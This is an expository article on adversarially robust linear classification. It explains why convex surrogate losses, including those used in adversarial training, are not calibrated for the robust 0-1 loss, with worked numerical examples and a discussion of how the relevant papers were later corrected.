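# Why no convex loss is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss, and what this means for adversarial training

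## Robust classification error and the losses minimised in its place

A classifier is a rule, fitted to labelled examples, that sorts new inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Neural networks are vulnerable to such examples, and so are much simpler models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images, but 99% after they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction was worse for the classifier. People can still read digits altered that much easily.

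Adversarially robust classification is the study of classifiers that withstand such changes. Their performance is measured by robust error, the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong or would get wrong after a permitted change. Training almost never minimises robust error directly. It minimises a smoother quantity, usually built from a convex function, in the hope that robust error will fall too. For linear classifiers, mathematical results show that this hope is in large part unjustified.

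### The setting

An input x is a vector of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, negative when it is wrong, and large when the score is far from zero on the correct side. The ordinary 0-1 loss is 1 if the margin is zero or less and 0 otherwise. The average of a loss over the distribution of examples is called its risk, and the risk of the 0-1 loss is the error rate.

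A linear classifier has the score f(x) = θ·x, the sum of the input's coordinates weighted by the entries of θ. Its decision boundary, where the score is zero, is a flat surface through the origin. Such classifiers are also called halfspaces. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020, corrected 2021), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, take inputs from the ball of radius 1 and weights of Euclidean length 1. Fixing the length of θ does not limit the possible predictions, because the sign of θ·x does not depend on that length. Because θ has length 1, |θ·x| is the distance from x to the boundary.

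Suppose an adversary can replace x with x + Δ, where Δ is any vector of length at most γ. The perturbation radius γ is a number between 0 and 1. The label stays the same, so γ should be small enough that the label remains correct for every permitted Δ. The robust 0-1 loss is 1 if some permitted Δ makes the margin zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. When γ = 0, it is the ordinary 0-1 loss.

### The robust loss of a linear classifier is a shifted 0-1 loss

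For a general classifier, computing the robust loss at one example means searching a whole ball of inputs. For a linear one the search takes a line of algebra. The margin after the move is

y·θ·(x + Δ) = y·θ·x + y·θ·Δ,

and the adversary controls only the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that term is at least −‖θ‖‖Δ‖, hence at least −γ when θ has length 1, and the choice Δ = −γyθ, a step of full length straight towards the boundary and beyond, attains this value. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by exactly γ, wherever x lies. The robust 0-1 loss is 1 when y·θ·x ≤ γ and 0 when y·θ·x > γ. It is the ordinary step function with its jump at γ instead of 0.

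If x lies within γ of the boundary, the robust loss is 1 whichever label x carries. So when both labels are equally likely, a classifier that puts x this close to the boundary, on either side, has an expected ordinary 0-1 loss of 1/2 but a robust loss of 1.

Bao and colleagues prove the identity in full, including a detail that the algebra omits. Their definition requires the perturbed input to lie in the unit ball, and a full step of length γ could leave it. But when the margin is between 0 and γ, the adversary need only move x straight onto the decision boundary, which shortens x and so keeps it in the ball. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi had already noted the identity in passing in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), and *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) labels the corresponding lemma "folklore".

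The vector θ = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and gives the input x = (0.5, 0.1), with label +1, a margin of 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. An adversary with γ = 0.3 lowers the margin most by subtracting 0.3·θ = (0.18, 0.24) from x, which gives the point (0.32, −0.14) and a margin of 0.08. The prediction is still correct, so the robust loss is 0. With γ = 0.4, the worst point is (0.26, −0.22), where the margin is −0.02, so the robust loss is 1.

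The argument carries over to other norms. If ‖·‖ is the norm that limits Δ, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by γ‖θ‖\*, where the dual norm ‖θ‖\* is the largest value of θ·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) state the identity in this form, for weights of any nonzero length, in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, which is why unit-length weights gave a shift of exactly γ. If the adversary may instead change every coordinate by up to γ (the maximum norm, common in work on images), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.4 in the example. With γ = 0.3 the shift is 0.42, more than the margin of 0.38, so the point that was safe from the Euclidean adversary can now be misclassified. The gap between the two shifts widens with the dimension d. Goodfellow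 and colleagues pointed out that if the weights have average magnitude m, the maximum-norm shift is γmd, so many tiny changes to the coordinates add up to one large change in the score.

Doubling θ doubles both the margin and the shift, so the robust 0-1 loss does not change. The losses used in training depend on the scale of θ, so fixing its length affects them.

### Why training minimises something else

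The 0-1 loss is hard to optimise because it is flat everywhere except at its jump. A small change in the weights usually leaves the loss unchanged, and the gradient gives no direction for improvement. The problem is also computationally hard, even for linear classifiers. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data that a conjunction of yes/no features labels correctly except for a small fraction ε. Conjunctions are themselves halfspaces, so a nearly perfect linear classifier exists. The paper proves that it is nonetheless NP-hard to find any linear classifier that is right on even a fraction 1/2 + ε of the data, although a constant guess already achieves 1/2. Minimising the robust 0-1 loss exactly is also intractable.

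The usual way out is a surrogate loss, and most often a margin loss φ(y·f(x)), which depends on the example only through the margin. Three will recur, written here for a margin α:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), which support vector machines minimise;
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−α)), which logistic regression minimises;
- the squared loss, (1 − α)².

| Margin α | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
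|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |

The hinge and logistic losses never increase as the margin grows, but the squared loss increases once the margin exceeds 1, and it has the same value at a margin of 2 as at a margin of 0.

All three are convex, meaning that the straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. Convexity can make the average loss easier to minimise, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. If the score is linear in the weights and φ is convex, the average loss is a convex function of the weights. Over a convex set of weights, every local minimum is then a global one, which standard algorithms find efficiently. The weights of length exactly 1, used in the theory for convenience, do not form a convex set, but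 algorithms let θ range over a ball or the whole space, which are convex. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) call linear prediction essentially the only situation in which a convex loss yields a convex optimisation problem, counting predictors that are linear in some transformed set of features. Training a neural network with the logistic loss, for example, is still a nonconvex problem.

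### Adversarial training

To train for robustness, one puts the adversary into the objective. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, already posed training as a contest of this kind, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that later work mostly follows:

minimise over the weights the average of [ max over permitted Δ of the loss at (x + Δ, y) ].

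The inner maximisation attacks the current classifier, and the outer minimisation fits the weights to the attacked data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution by projected gradient descent. They start from a random point in the permitted region around x and repeatedly step in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the region whenever a step leaves it. They then update the weights as in ordinary training, using the perturbed input in place of the original. Their loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss.

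When the inner loss is a margin loss φ, the quantity that adversarial training minimises is the supremum loss, the largest value of φ(y·f(x′)) over all x′ within γ of x. For linear classifiers it has a closed form. If φ is nonincreasing, the perturbation that makes the loss largest is the one that makes the margin smallest, and the worst margin is already known. So

max over Δ of φ(y·θ·(x + Δ)) = φ(y·θ·x − γ‖θ‖\*),

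which for Euclidean perturbations and unit-length weights is φ(α − γ), with α the margin of the unperturbed input. The supremum loss is again a margin loss, moved sideways by the same γ as the 0-1 loss. No search is needed and no approximation enters.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the logistic case for maximum-norm perturbations. (Their printed formula also multiplies the shift by the label, which is correct only for y = +1.) They compared it with L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute weights to the training objective. Adversarial training puts the same sum inside the loss, so its effect fades once the margins are large. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) treat general norms and build fast solvers on the closed form in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The objective remains convex in θ because the worst margin y·θ·x − γ‖θ‖\*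 is a linear function minus a convex one, hence concave, and a nonincreasing convex function of a concave function is convex.

The squared loss is not monotone, so the argument for monotone losses does not cover it. It is convex, however, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so only the two extreme shifts of the score need checking. For labels of ±1, Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a worst-case loss of (|1 − α| + γ‖θ‖\*)². In the setting of Bao and colleagues, no margin exceeds 1, and the expression reduces to (1 − α + γ)², which is the squared loss shifted by γ, as with the other losses.

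### Does a small surrogate loss mean a small robust error?

In the numerical example, where the margin is 0.38, increasing γ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the shifted hinge loss from 0.92 to 1.02 and the robust 0-1 loss from 0 to 1. The two losses measure different things at a single point, but the important question is whether a classifier that nearly minimises a shifted convex loss also nearly minimises the robust error.

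The easy case is when a classifier's average shifted hinge loss is close to zero. This loss is never below the robust 0-1 loss, so the robust error is then close to zero too. Mądry and colleagues appeal to a guarantee of this type when they observe that a nearly vanishing adversarial loss means a perfectly robust model. The guarantee does not help when the loss cannot get near zero, either because the labels are noisy or because the class of classifiers is too limited. With unit-length weights and inputs in the unit ball, the shifted hinge loss is at least γ on every example, because the margin is at most 1.

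A one-dimensional example adapted from Ben-David and colleagues shows what can then go wrong. In it, 45% of the data lies at 0.01 with label +1 and 45% at −0.01 with label −1. The remaining 10% lies far out with the opposite pattern, half of it at −1 with label +1 and half at +1 with label −1. The only unit-length classifiers are θ = 1 and θ = −1. With γ = 0.005, the robust error is 10% for θ = 1 and 90% for θ = −1. Yet the average shifted hinge loss is higher for θ = 1 (1.096) than for θ = −1 (0.914), because the few distant points outweigh the many close ones.

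This happens because one straight boundary has to fit all the inputs, not because of the adversary. Setting γ to zero lowers both averages by 0.005 but does not change their order, and Ben-David and colleagues showed that every convex loss fails on examples of this sort in ordinary linear classification. To isolate the adversary's effect, one has to compare the losses at a single input, which removes the need to fit the others with the same boundary. Bao and colleagues proved that even in this setting, no convex margin loss is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss of linear classifiers.

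## What it means for a surrogate loss to be calibrated

### Risk at a single input

Fix an input x, and let η be the probability that its label is +1. If a linear classifier gives x the score α, the margin is α with probability η and −α with probability 1 − η. A margin loss φ therefore has the expected value

C(α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

at x. This is the conditional risk, and its average over all inputs is the classifier's risk.

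The minimum conditional risk at x is the lowest value of C(α) over the scores α that classifiers in the class can give x. In two or more dimensions, linear classifiers with unit-length weights can give x any score from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖, so the minimum depends on x as well as on η. A classifier's excess conditional risk at x is its conditional risk there minus this minimum.

The same definitions apply to the 0-1 losses. For an input of length 1 with η = 0.7 and a perturbation radius of γ = 0.3, the conditional risks are:

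| Score α | Ordinary 0-1 loss | Robust 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| between 0 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| between −0.3 and 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| below −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The minimum is 0.3 for both losses. Under the robust loss, a score within γ of zero is worse than a score more than γ from zero on the wrong side, because it counts as an error for both labels. If x has length γ or less, every linear classifier gives it a score within γ of zero. All of them then have robust conditional risk 1 at x, so the excess is 0.

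A score of exactly 0 needs a convention. Under the ordinary 0-1 loss defined earlier, it counts as an error for both labels. In the theorems on ordinary classification, it counts instead as a prediction of one fixed label, so that every score is equally good when η = 1/2.

### Calibration and uniform calibration

A surrogate loss is calibrated for a target loss, over a class of classifiers, if for every ε > 0, every η between 0 and 1 and every input x there is a δ > 0 such that, for all classifiers in the class,

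excess conditional surrogate risk below δ ⟹ excess conditional target risk below ε.

The tolerance δ may depend on ε, η and x, but not on the classifier. The definition covers every η at every x, even combinations that do not occur in a particular data distribution.

Uniform calibration is stricter because, for every ε, a single δ > 0 must work for all η and x. A loss can be calibrated without being uniformly calibrated. Bao and colleagues prove that the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α) shifted sideways by 0.5, which is nonconvex, is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss of linear classifiers, but it is not uniformly calibrated. For γ = 0.3 and η = 1/2, scores more than 0.3 from zero have no excess robust risk, and scores closer to zero have an excess of 1/2. To exclude the scores closer to zero, δ can be at most 0.022 for an input of length 1, 0.0019 for length 0.4 and 0.00017 for length 0.31. As the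 length of x falls towards γ, the lowest surrogate risk available at x approaches that of the non-robust score γ, so no single positive δ works for all inputs, even though each input has one that works.

### The calibration function

Those three values of δ come from the calibration function, which Ingo Steinwart introduced in 2007. The function δ(ε, η, x) is the smallest excess conditional surrogate risk among all classifiers in the class whose excess conditional target risk is at least ε. (Strictly, it is an infimum, and it is infinite if no such classifier exists.) Bao (2020) explains it in the lecture slides *Calibrated Surrogate Losses and Robust Learning* as the contrapositive of the definition of calibration. If every classifier with a target excess of at least ε has a surrogate excess of at least δ, then every classifier with a surrogate excess below δ has a target excess below ε.

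A surrogate is calibrated exactly when δ(ε, η, x) is positive for every ε > 0, every η and every x. The uniform calibration function δ(ε) is the infimum of δ(ε, η, x) over all η and x. The surrogate is uniformly calibrated exactly when δ(ε) is positive for every ε > 0.

### The ordinary 0-1 loss as a baseline

Bartlett and colleagues worked out the case with no adversary, where the classifier can assign any score to any input. A score with the sign of the more probable label then has no excess error, and a score with the other sign has an excess of |2η − 1|, the difference between the two label probabilities. For a continuous loss and any ε up to |2η − 1|, the calibration function equals the lowest surrogate risk among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, minus the lowest surrogate risk among all scores. For larger ε it is infinite. Calibration means that this difference in risk is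 positive whenever η differs from 1/2.

For the logistic loss at η = 0.7, the conditional risk is

C(α) = 0.7·log(1 + e^(−α)) + 0.3·log(1 + e^α),

and its derivative is 1/(1 + e^(−α)) − 0.7. The derivative is zero when α = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where the conditional risk is 0.611. Since C is convex and decreases up to that point, the best score among those that are zero or negative is 0, with a conditional risk of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The gap is 0.082. Any classifier whose excess conditional logistic risk at this input is below 0.082 predicts the more probable label, and any classifier that predicts the other label errs there with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3.

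The same calculation works for the robust loss. With γ = 0.3 and an input of length 1, the scores to exclude are all those up to 0.3. Among these, 0.3 has the lowest conditional risk, 0.644. The gap shrinks to 0.033 but remains positive, so the logistic loss also passes the robust test at this value of η.

For convex losses Bartlett and colleagues reduced the ordinary test to a condition on a single point: a convex margin loss is calibrated for the ordinary 0-1 loss if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and its slope there is negative. The "if" part takes a few lines. The slope of the conditional risk at α = 0 is

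ηφ′(0) − (1 − η)φ′(0) = (2η − 1)φ′(0),

which is negative when η > 1/2 and φ′(0) < 0. Some positive score therefore has a lower conditional risk than the score 0. No negative score does, because a convex function that is falling at 0 is at least as high everywhere to the left. So the gap is positive, and by symmetry the same holds for η < 1/2.

The hinge, logistic and squared losses all meet the condition. The hinge loss has a kink at 1, which does not affect calibration, but a kink at 0 prevents it. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is strictly convex and decreasing, with slope −2 just left of zero and −1 just right of it. At η = 0.6, its conditional risk decreases until the score reaches 0 and increases after that, so the minimum is at exactly 0. Scores slightly below 0 have a risk arbitrarily close to the minimum but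 still predict the less probable label. This loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so being an upper bound on the target loss does not make a surrogate calibrated.

For linear classifiers, a negative slope at γ is not the right condition for calibration, even though the robust 0-1 loss jumps at γ instead of 0. Bao raises this condition as a conjecture in the slides and rejects it. Moving the jump changes the problem because the shift applies to the margin, not the score. The jump is at a score of γ for the label +1 and at −γ for the label −1. The scores between −γ and γ form a band that is wrong for both labels, which ordinary classification does not have.

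### From single inputs to the whole distribution

Uniform calibration gives a numerical bound on error. At each input, by the definition of δ, a classifier's surrogate excess is at least δ(target excess). To average this over inputs, one replaces δ by the largest convex function δ\*\* that is nowhere above it, with δ(0) set to 0. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so

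δ\*\*(average target excess) ≤ average surrogate excess.

For the 0-1 losses, if δ is positive for every attainable ε > 0, then so is δ\*\*, and inverting δ\*\* gives a bound on the target excess. *Surrogate Loss Functions*, a chapter of Steinwart and Christmann's textbook on support vector machines, lists these functions for ordinary classification: ε for the hinge loss, ε² for the squared loss and at least ε²/2 for the logistic loss. So if a classifier's surrogate risk is within 0.005 of the minimum over all classifiers, its error rate is within 0.005 of the minimum for the hinge loss, 0.071 for the squared loss and 0.1 for the logistic loss.

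The chapter also proves that, for margin losses and the ordinary 0-1 loss, calibration and uniform calibration are equivalent when classifiers are unrestricted. For a given ε, only values of η with |2η − 1| ≥ ε matter. The gap varies continuously with η, so if it is positive at each of these values, it stays above some positive number. This reasoning does not apply to robust linear classification, where the length of x also matters. There, the shifted sigmoid loss is calibrated but not uniformly calibrated, so no bound of this kind can hold for it across all distributions. Such a bound would also hold for distributions concentrated on a single input, where risk and conditional risk are the same, which would make the loss uniformly calibrated.

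What one ultimately wants from a surrogate is consistency: for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers in the class whose surrogate excess risk tends to zero should have a target excess risk that tends to zero. Here excess risk means risk minus the lowest risk attainable in the class. Calibration is about the excess at each input, and the two kinds of excess match only if

lowest risk in the class = average over inputs of the minimum conditional risk.

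This condition is called minimisability. If it holds for both the surrogate and the target, and the target is bounded, then calibration implies consistency on that distribution. Minimisability always holds when the class contains all measurable classifiers, because one can then choose the score at each input separately.

With linear classifiers, a single θ sets the scores at every input, so the condition can fail. It fails in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the few distant points have the opposite pattern to the close ones. At each input taken alone, either θ = 1 or θ = −1 is robustly correct, so the minimum conditional robust risks average 0. But every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 10%. For the shifted hinge loss, the minimum conditional risks average 0.896, and the lowest risk of any one classifier is 0.914. Bao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that calibration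 was enough for consistency, but they withdrew the claim in 2021.

The converse needs no such condition. If a loss is not calibrated, there is some x and some η at which classifiers can approach the minimum surrogate risk while their target excess stays above a fixed ε. The loss is then not consistent on a distribution concentrated at that x, with that η. So proving that a loss is not calibrated also proves that it is inconsistent for at least one distribution, whatever the class.

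### The corrected definition

The 2020 version of the paper by Bao and colleagues defined calibration differently. It minimized the conditional risk over inputs as well as classifiers, so the minimum depended only on η. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) named the resulting property pseudo-calibration. Because pseudo-calibration compares a classifier's risk at x with a minimum that may be unattainable at x, it can make a calibrated loss appear uncalibrated or an uncalibrated loss appear calibrated.

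Under the 2020 definition, a loss can wrongly count as uncalibrated. At x = 0, every linear classifier has a score of 0. If η = 1/2, the conditional hinge risk there is 1, which is also its lowest value at any input. The robust conditional risk is also 1, but it can be as low as 1/2 at inputs farther from 0. The hinge loss therefore fails the 2020 definition, because its risk is minimal at x = 0 and the robust risk is not. Yet no linear classifier could do better at this input, so the excess there is 0 under the correct definition.

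Pseudo-calibration can also place no requirement on a loss at some inputs. For the logistic loss at η = 0.7, the score at an input of length 0.5 is at most 0.5, so the conditional risk there is at least 0.624, while longer inputs can reach the minimum of 0.611. If δ is below 0.013, no classifier comes within δ of that minimum at the shorter input, so the definition doesn't constrain the loss there.

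Awasthi, Frank and colleagues proved that if the minimum robust conditional risk is the same at every input, a loss that is not pseudo-calibrated is not calibrated either. Linear classifiers do not meet this condition, because of the inputs of length γ or less. The 2020 theorem therefore did not by itself show that convex losses are not calibrated in the proper sense.

The conclusion was nevertheless right. In their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues take the minimum over classifiers with x held fixed, adjust the proof, and keep the theorem's original wording. Their theorem on nonconvex losses needed a stricter condition. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, independently proved the negative result under the correct definition. Both proofs rule out even the weaker, non-uniform form of calibration, and therefore uniform calibration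 too.

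## Why no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear classifiers

Bao and colleagues consider inputs in the unit ball, linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, and a perturbation radius γ strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that for any convex function φ from the reals to the nonnegative reals, the margin loss φ(y·θ·x) is not calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss over these classifiers.

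Convexity is the only substantial assumption. The loss need not be decreasing, differentiable or an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. In ordinary classification, the slope at 0 determines whether a convex loss is calibrated, but with an adversary none of these losses is calibrated.

### The proof

Calibration fails if, for some input x and label probability η, a classifier minimizes the surrogate risk but not the robust risk. Any x with norm greater than γ works when η = 1/2, meaning that both labels are equally likely.

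A score α in the band |α| ≤ γ is wrong for both labels, so its conditional robust risk is 1, while a score outside the band has a conditional robust risk of 1/2. The classifier θ = x/‖x‖ gives x the score ‖x‖, which is outside the band because ‖x‖ > γ. So the minimum robust risk at x is 1/2, and every classifier that gives x a score in the band has an excess robust risk of 1/2.

The conditional surrogate risk at η = 1/2 is ½[φ(α) + φ(−α)]. Bao and colleagues call the sum in brackets the even part of φ, leaving out the factor ½ of the usual definition. The even part is convex, because φ(−α) is the mirror image of a convex function and a sum of convex functions is convex. It is also symmetric about 0. A function with both properties is lowest at 0, because 0 lies midway between α and −α:

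φ(0) = φ(½·α + ½·(−α)) ≤ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

The left side is the conditional surrogate risk of the score 0, and the right side is that of the score α.

In two or more dimensions, some θ of length 1 is perpendicular to x. The classifier it defines has score 0 at x, so its decision boundary passes through x. By the inequality, no classifier has a lower surrogate risk at x, so this classifier's surrogate excess is 0. Its robust excess is 1/2. Its surrogate excess is therefore below every δ > 0, but its robust excess is not below ε = 1/2. No δ satisfies the definition of calibration for this ε, so the loss is not calibrated.

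The same classifier causes no trouble in ordinary classification. When η = 1/2 and a score of 0 counts as a prediction of one fixed label, every score has an ordinary 0-1 risk of 1/2. Calibration then requires nothing at η = 1/2, and it does not matter where the surrogate has its minimum. For the robust loss, Bao and colleagues show that calibration amounts to two requirements at each input longer than γ:

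- at η = 1/2, the lowest surrogate risk among scores in the band must be higher than the lowest among all attainable scores;
- at every η above 1/2, the lowest surrogate risk among scores up to γ must be higher than the lowest among all attainable scores.

The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry. The logistic loss met the requirement in the earlier example, where η = 0.7 and γ = 0.3, but no convex loss can meet it at η = 1/2.

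The proof needs at least two dimensions. In one dimension, the only weights of length 1 are 1 and −1, so the only scores at x are x and −x, and no classifier scores 0 at an input with |x| > γ. The hinge loss is calibrated in this case. Both scores lie outside the band, so they are equally good when η = 1/2, and when η > 1/2 the score |x| has a lower hinge risk than −|x| by 2(2η − 1)|x|. The proof also needs γ < 1. If γ were 1 or more, every input would lie within γ of every decision boundary, so all classifiers would have a robust risk of 1 everywhere and every loss would be trivially calibrated.

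### The argument in numbers

Let γ = 0.1, and let x = (0.5, 0) have each label with probability 1/2. The classifier θ = (0, 1) gives x the score 0, and θ = (1, 0) gives it the score 0.5. Other directions give the scores in between. The conditional risks are:

| Score α | Robust 0-1 | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.694 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.704 | 1.09 | 1 |
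| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 1.25 | 1 |

For the squared loss, the average of (1 − α)² and (1 + α)² is 1 + α², which has its only minimum at 0, as the logistic loss does. At this input, minimising either loss closely enough therefore puts the classifier's score inside the band, where its robust risk is 1. This happens whenever the logistic risk is within 0.0012 of its minimum or the squared risk is within 0.01 of its minimum.

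The hinge loss fails in a milder way. For a score α between −1 and 1, the hinge risk is the average of 1 − α and 1 + α, which is always 1. Every linear classifier therefore minimises the hinge risk at this input, including θ = (0, 1). The hinge loss doesn't favour the bad score, but calibration still fails because the bad score is also a minimiser. The difference between the hinge and logistic losses matters when the labels are less noisy than a coin toss, which the next section covers.

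If all the data lies at this one input, training to the exact minimum of the logistic risk puts the decision boundary through that input. The robust error is then 100%, although θ = (1, 0) achieves 50%.

Convex margin losses are not calibrated because a score of 0 minimizes their expected value at any input where the two labels are equally likely. Moving the score away from 0 lowers the loss for one label and raises it for the other, and convexity makes the rise at least as large as the fall. At such an input, a score near 0 does no harm under the ordinary 0-1 loss but is the worst choice under the robust loss.

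### Changes that leave the argument intact

The theorem still applies if the surrogate is shifted to match the robust 0-1 loss, which jumps at γ instead of 0, because φ(α − β) is a convex function of α for every β. On the score axis, the shift moves the loss for the label +1 to the right by β and the loss for the label −1 to the left by β, so their sum stays symmetric about 0. With β = 0.1, the logistic risk in the example is 0.744 at a score of 0 and 0.775 at 0.5, and the hinge risk is 1.1 at every attainable score. Bao and colleagues also derived the calibration functions of the shifted hinge and squared losses and confirmed that neither is calibrated.

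Rescaling the loss, by replacing φ(α) with a·φ(bα) for positive a and b, also preserves convexity. A steeper loss is closer to the jump of the 0-1 loss near 0, but it also increases the loss on large wrong margins. For the logistic loss with b = 10, the risk is still 0.693 at a score of 0, but it rises to 2.507 at 0.5. The advantage of the non-robust score grows from 0.031 without rescaling to 1.81.

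The negative result also holds when the weights are normalized differently. Giving them length B instead of 1 is only another rescaling, because it multiplies every score and the half-width of the band by B. For an adversary limited in some other norm, the half-width is γ‖θ‖\*, and one can fix the dual norm ‖θ‖\* at 1. In two or more dimensions, any nonzero vector perpendicular to x, divided by its dual norm, is then a suitable θ that gives x a score of 0. Adding an intercept does not help either. It adds more classifiers whose boundary passes through x, and it extends the negative result to one dimension, where the result does not hold without an intercept.

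Practical algorithms usually let the length of θ vary, which changes the failure but does not remove it. In the example, θ = (0.01, 0) has a score of 0.005 at x, and its band has a half-width of 0.001. So it is as robust as (1, 0), and its logistic risk is only about 0.000003 above the minimum. A classifier with near-minimal logistic risk can therefore have a robust risk below 1, but it can still have a robust risk of 1, as θ = (0, 1) does with exactly the minimum logistic risk. The logistic loss now fails in the same way the hinge loss did with weights of length 1.

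For a nonincreasing φ and weights of length 1, the supremum loss is the shifted loss with β = γ. The two classifiers in the example therefore have the same risks, 0.744 and 0.775, under adversarial training with the logistic loss, and the classifier that the adversary always defeats has the lower risk. Awasthi and colleagues prove this case directly by showing that, at η = 1/2, the minimum conditional risk of the supremum loss is φ(−γ), which a score of 0 attains.

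Their proof assumes that φ is nonincreasing, but the general theorem also covers convex losses that are not monotone, such as the squared loss. For weights of length 1, the supremum loss is the largest value of φ(α + t) over all t between −γ and γ. For each t, φ(α + t) is convex in α, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the supremum loss is also a convex margin loss.

The supremum loss is still not calibrated if the length of θ can vary. For a nonincreasing φ, its conditional risk at η = 1/2 is at least φ(−γ‖θ‖), which is at least φ(0). If θ is perpendicular to x and shrinks towards zero, the conditional risk equals φ(−γ‖θ‖) and approaches its minimum, φ(0), but the robust risk remains 1 as long as θ is not exactly zero.

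Adversarial training thus fails here, even though it fully accounts for the adversary, because it applies a convex function to the worst margin. For linear classifiers the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so the failure does not come from errors in approximating the inner maximisation.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers only margin losses, which use the same function φ for both labels. The even-part argument does not apply directly to a loss that treats the labels differently. If the logistic loss counts double when the label is +1, the best score in the example at η = 1/2 is 0.5, which is outside the band. But the problem reappears at η = 1/3, where the double weight exactly offsets the lower probability of the label +1. There the conditional risk is (2/3)[φ(α) + φ(−α)], which is lowest at α = 0. The robust risk at that score is 1, but the minimum robust risk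 is 1/3.

The same happens with any pair of losses, one for each label, that are convex in the score. The conditional risk of a calibrated loss must be lowest only at scores above γ when η = 1, and only at scores below −γ when η = 0. This risk changes continuously as η falls from 1 to 0. Because it is also convex, its minimizers at each η form a single point or an interval, and they cannot jump across the band. A score of 0 must therefore be a minimizer at some η, and its robust excess there is at least 1/2. For the logistic loss, the minimizer is log(η/(1 − η)) whenever x is long enough to allow that score, and it passes through every value in the band as η changes. A nonconvex loss can have separate minima on the two sides of the band, so its minimizer can jump from one side to the other.

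This result does not cover losses that depend on more than the label and the score at x. For a nonlinear classifier, the supremum loss depends on the scores at all points within γ of x, which the margin at x does not determine. Nonlinear classifiers therefore require separate arguments, which a later section covers.

The theorem also concerns calibration over all values of η. If the data contains no inputs with η near 1/2, some convex losses satisfy the definition restricted to the remaining values. The theorem does not give how much robust error a convex loss adds on a particular dataset. In the one-input example, the loss adds 50 percentage points, but it may add none for an input with noiseless labels.

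### The dispute over a score of exactly zero

The proof relies on a classifier with score 0, and researchers differ on how to count that score. Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues count a margin of 0 as an error for both labels. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) object to this definition in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* and prefer to count a score of 0 as a prediction of +1.

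Meunier and colleagues give a counterexample with no adversary. Every input is 0 on the real line, the two labels are equally likely, and the classifier can be any function. For every convex margin loss, the function that is 0 everywhere minimises the surrogate risk. If the 0-1 loss is defined to count a score of 0 as an error for both labels, this function has an error rate of 1, while any nonzero constant function has an error rate of 1/2. Under this definition, no convex loss would be consistent even for ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical results. They conclude that the definition is unsuitable for studying consistency.

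The objection is correct when γ = 0, but it does not affect the theorem, where γ is positive. Suppose a score of 0 counts as a prediction of +1. For a linear classifier, the adversary can cause an error on the label +1 if some permitted perturbation makes the score negative, which happens when α < γ. It can cause an error on the label −1 if some permitted perturbation brings the score to 0 or above, which happens when α ≥ −γ. Scores with −γ ≤ α < γ are therefore wrong for both labels. The two conventions disagree only at α = γ, so a score of 0 has a robust risk of 1 under both.

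The failure does not depend on the score being exactly 0. With γ = 0.1, classifiers with scores of 0.05, 0.005 and so on also have a robust risk of 1 in the example, and their logistic risks approach the minimum. In the counterexample without an adversary, a small positive score gives the optimal error rate of 1/2 under either convention.

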